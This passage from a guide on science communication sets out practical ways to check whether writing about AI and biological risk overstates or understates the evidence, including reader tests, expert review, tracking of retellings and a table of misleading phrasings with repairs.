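| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 |

These differences are much larger than O'Keefe and Hoeken's typical result, probably because the rewriting changed the claims as well as the style. It removed misleading statements and added cautions, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. The 0-to-10 question had no correct answer, so the trials show that exaggeration raises hopes, but not whether the rewritten stories left readers with the right amount of hope or too little. A test on AI and biology should therefore include a question about a figure that the source gives.

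### Checks for an afternoon

Teams without money for a survey can still catch common mistakes.

One test is to read the text aloud to five people who are new to the subject, one at a time. Each person should stop you when something is unclear, then explain the claim as if to a friend. If three in ten people would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the five makes it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If only one in ten would make it, the chance falls to 41%, so the test may miss rarer mistakes.

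**One sceptical and one concerned expert should review the material.** Each should mark any sentence that overstates or understates the evidence, and cite that evidence. Some virologists interviewed in *Virologist Opinions* asked why AI would be better than nature at making pathogens worse, or why an attacker would need AI when biology is already deadly. A sceptical reviewer may raise similar objections. The text needn't answer every objection, but it shouldn't rely on readers overlooking them. Complaints from both experts don't prove that the text is balanced, since both may have found real errors.

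Experts need the original results as well as the draft, because skilful wording can mislead them too. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes an experiment in which cancer researchers rated treatments as more beneficial, by 0.71 points on average, when the trial summaries they read exaggerated the results.

One way to test a draft is to have a reader write a headline for it from memory. If the headline is "AI doubles pandemic risk", the reader missed the baseline risk and the condition the estimate depends on, and a journalist in a hurry may miss them too. Rewriting the first sentence usually fixes this.

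### Keep checking after release

Communicators can check what other writers took from a text by collecting about ten of its first retellings and marking each as overstated, fair or understated. If several contain the same error, they can look for its origin in their own summary. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 medical trials from the paper's abstract to the news. Of the 17 press releases for trials whose abstracts presented the results misleadingly, 16 repeated the distortion. Only 3 of the other 24 press releases introduced one. This doesn't prove that the abstracts caused the later errors, but it is a good reason to correct the abstract before blaming reporters.

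A survey link on a web page gives weaker evidence than a randomised test, because the people who respond may be unusual. Even Boutron and colleagues sent 80,763 invitations to get 900 participants. Such a survey also misses everyone who never saw the page. *Can public education campaigns equitably counter the use of substandard and falsified medical products in African countries?* counts reaching the audience as a separate condition for success, along with being understood, seeming important and trustworthy, and giving people something they can do.

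Zhou et al. and Hou et al. measured readers' reactions in the same session as the reading. Asking some readers the same questions a week later would show what they remember, which is closer to what they will use when they vote or talk to friends. The text also needs review whenever a new trial or model changes the finding.

### Signs of trouble and how to repair them

An editor can spot many problems without running a test, but colour is easy to overlook. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which red made risks seem greater in several cultures, and people struggled to tell whether orange or yellow meant more danger.

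| Sign in the draft | Likely error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Doubles the risk", with no baseline | Overstates | Give both probabilities and the period |
| "Up to" or "as high as" | Overstates | Put the central figure first, then the whole range |
| "AI can make a virus", based on a written test | Overstates | Name the task that people or models completed |
| A prediction described as a result | Overstates | Write "predicted", and say whether anyone tested it |
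| Red type, or coloured icons without the uncoloured ones | Overstates | Use a neutral colour and show the full number of icons |
| A story about a successful attack only | Overstates | Add a failed attempt and the estimated chance of success |
| "No significant difference", with nothing else | Understates | Give the counts, the interval and the size of effect the study could have missed |
| "Very unlikely", with no number or damage | Understates | Give the probability and the number of deaths in one sentence |
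| "There is no evidence that…" | Understates | Say whether anyone has looked, and how well |
| "AI adds little risk", based on a trial with novices | Understates | Name the group, and say that the result doesn't cover experts |
| "The safeguards blocked it" | Understates | Say what got through as well |
| A present-tense claim about an old model | Either | Use the past tense and give the model's date |
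| "Experts say" | Either | Say how many, from which field, and what the question was |
| The main limitation in the last paragraph | Either | Move it into the sentence that makes the claim |
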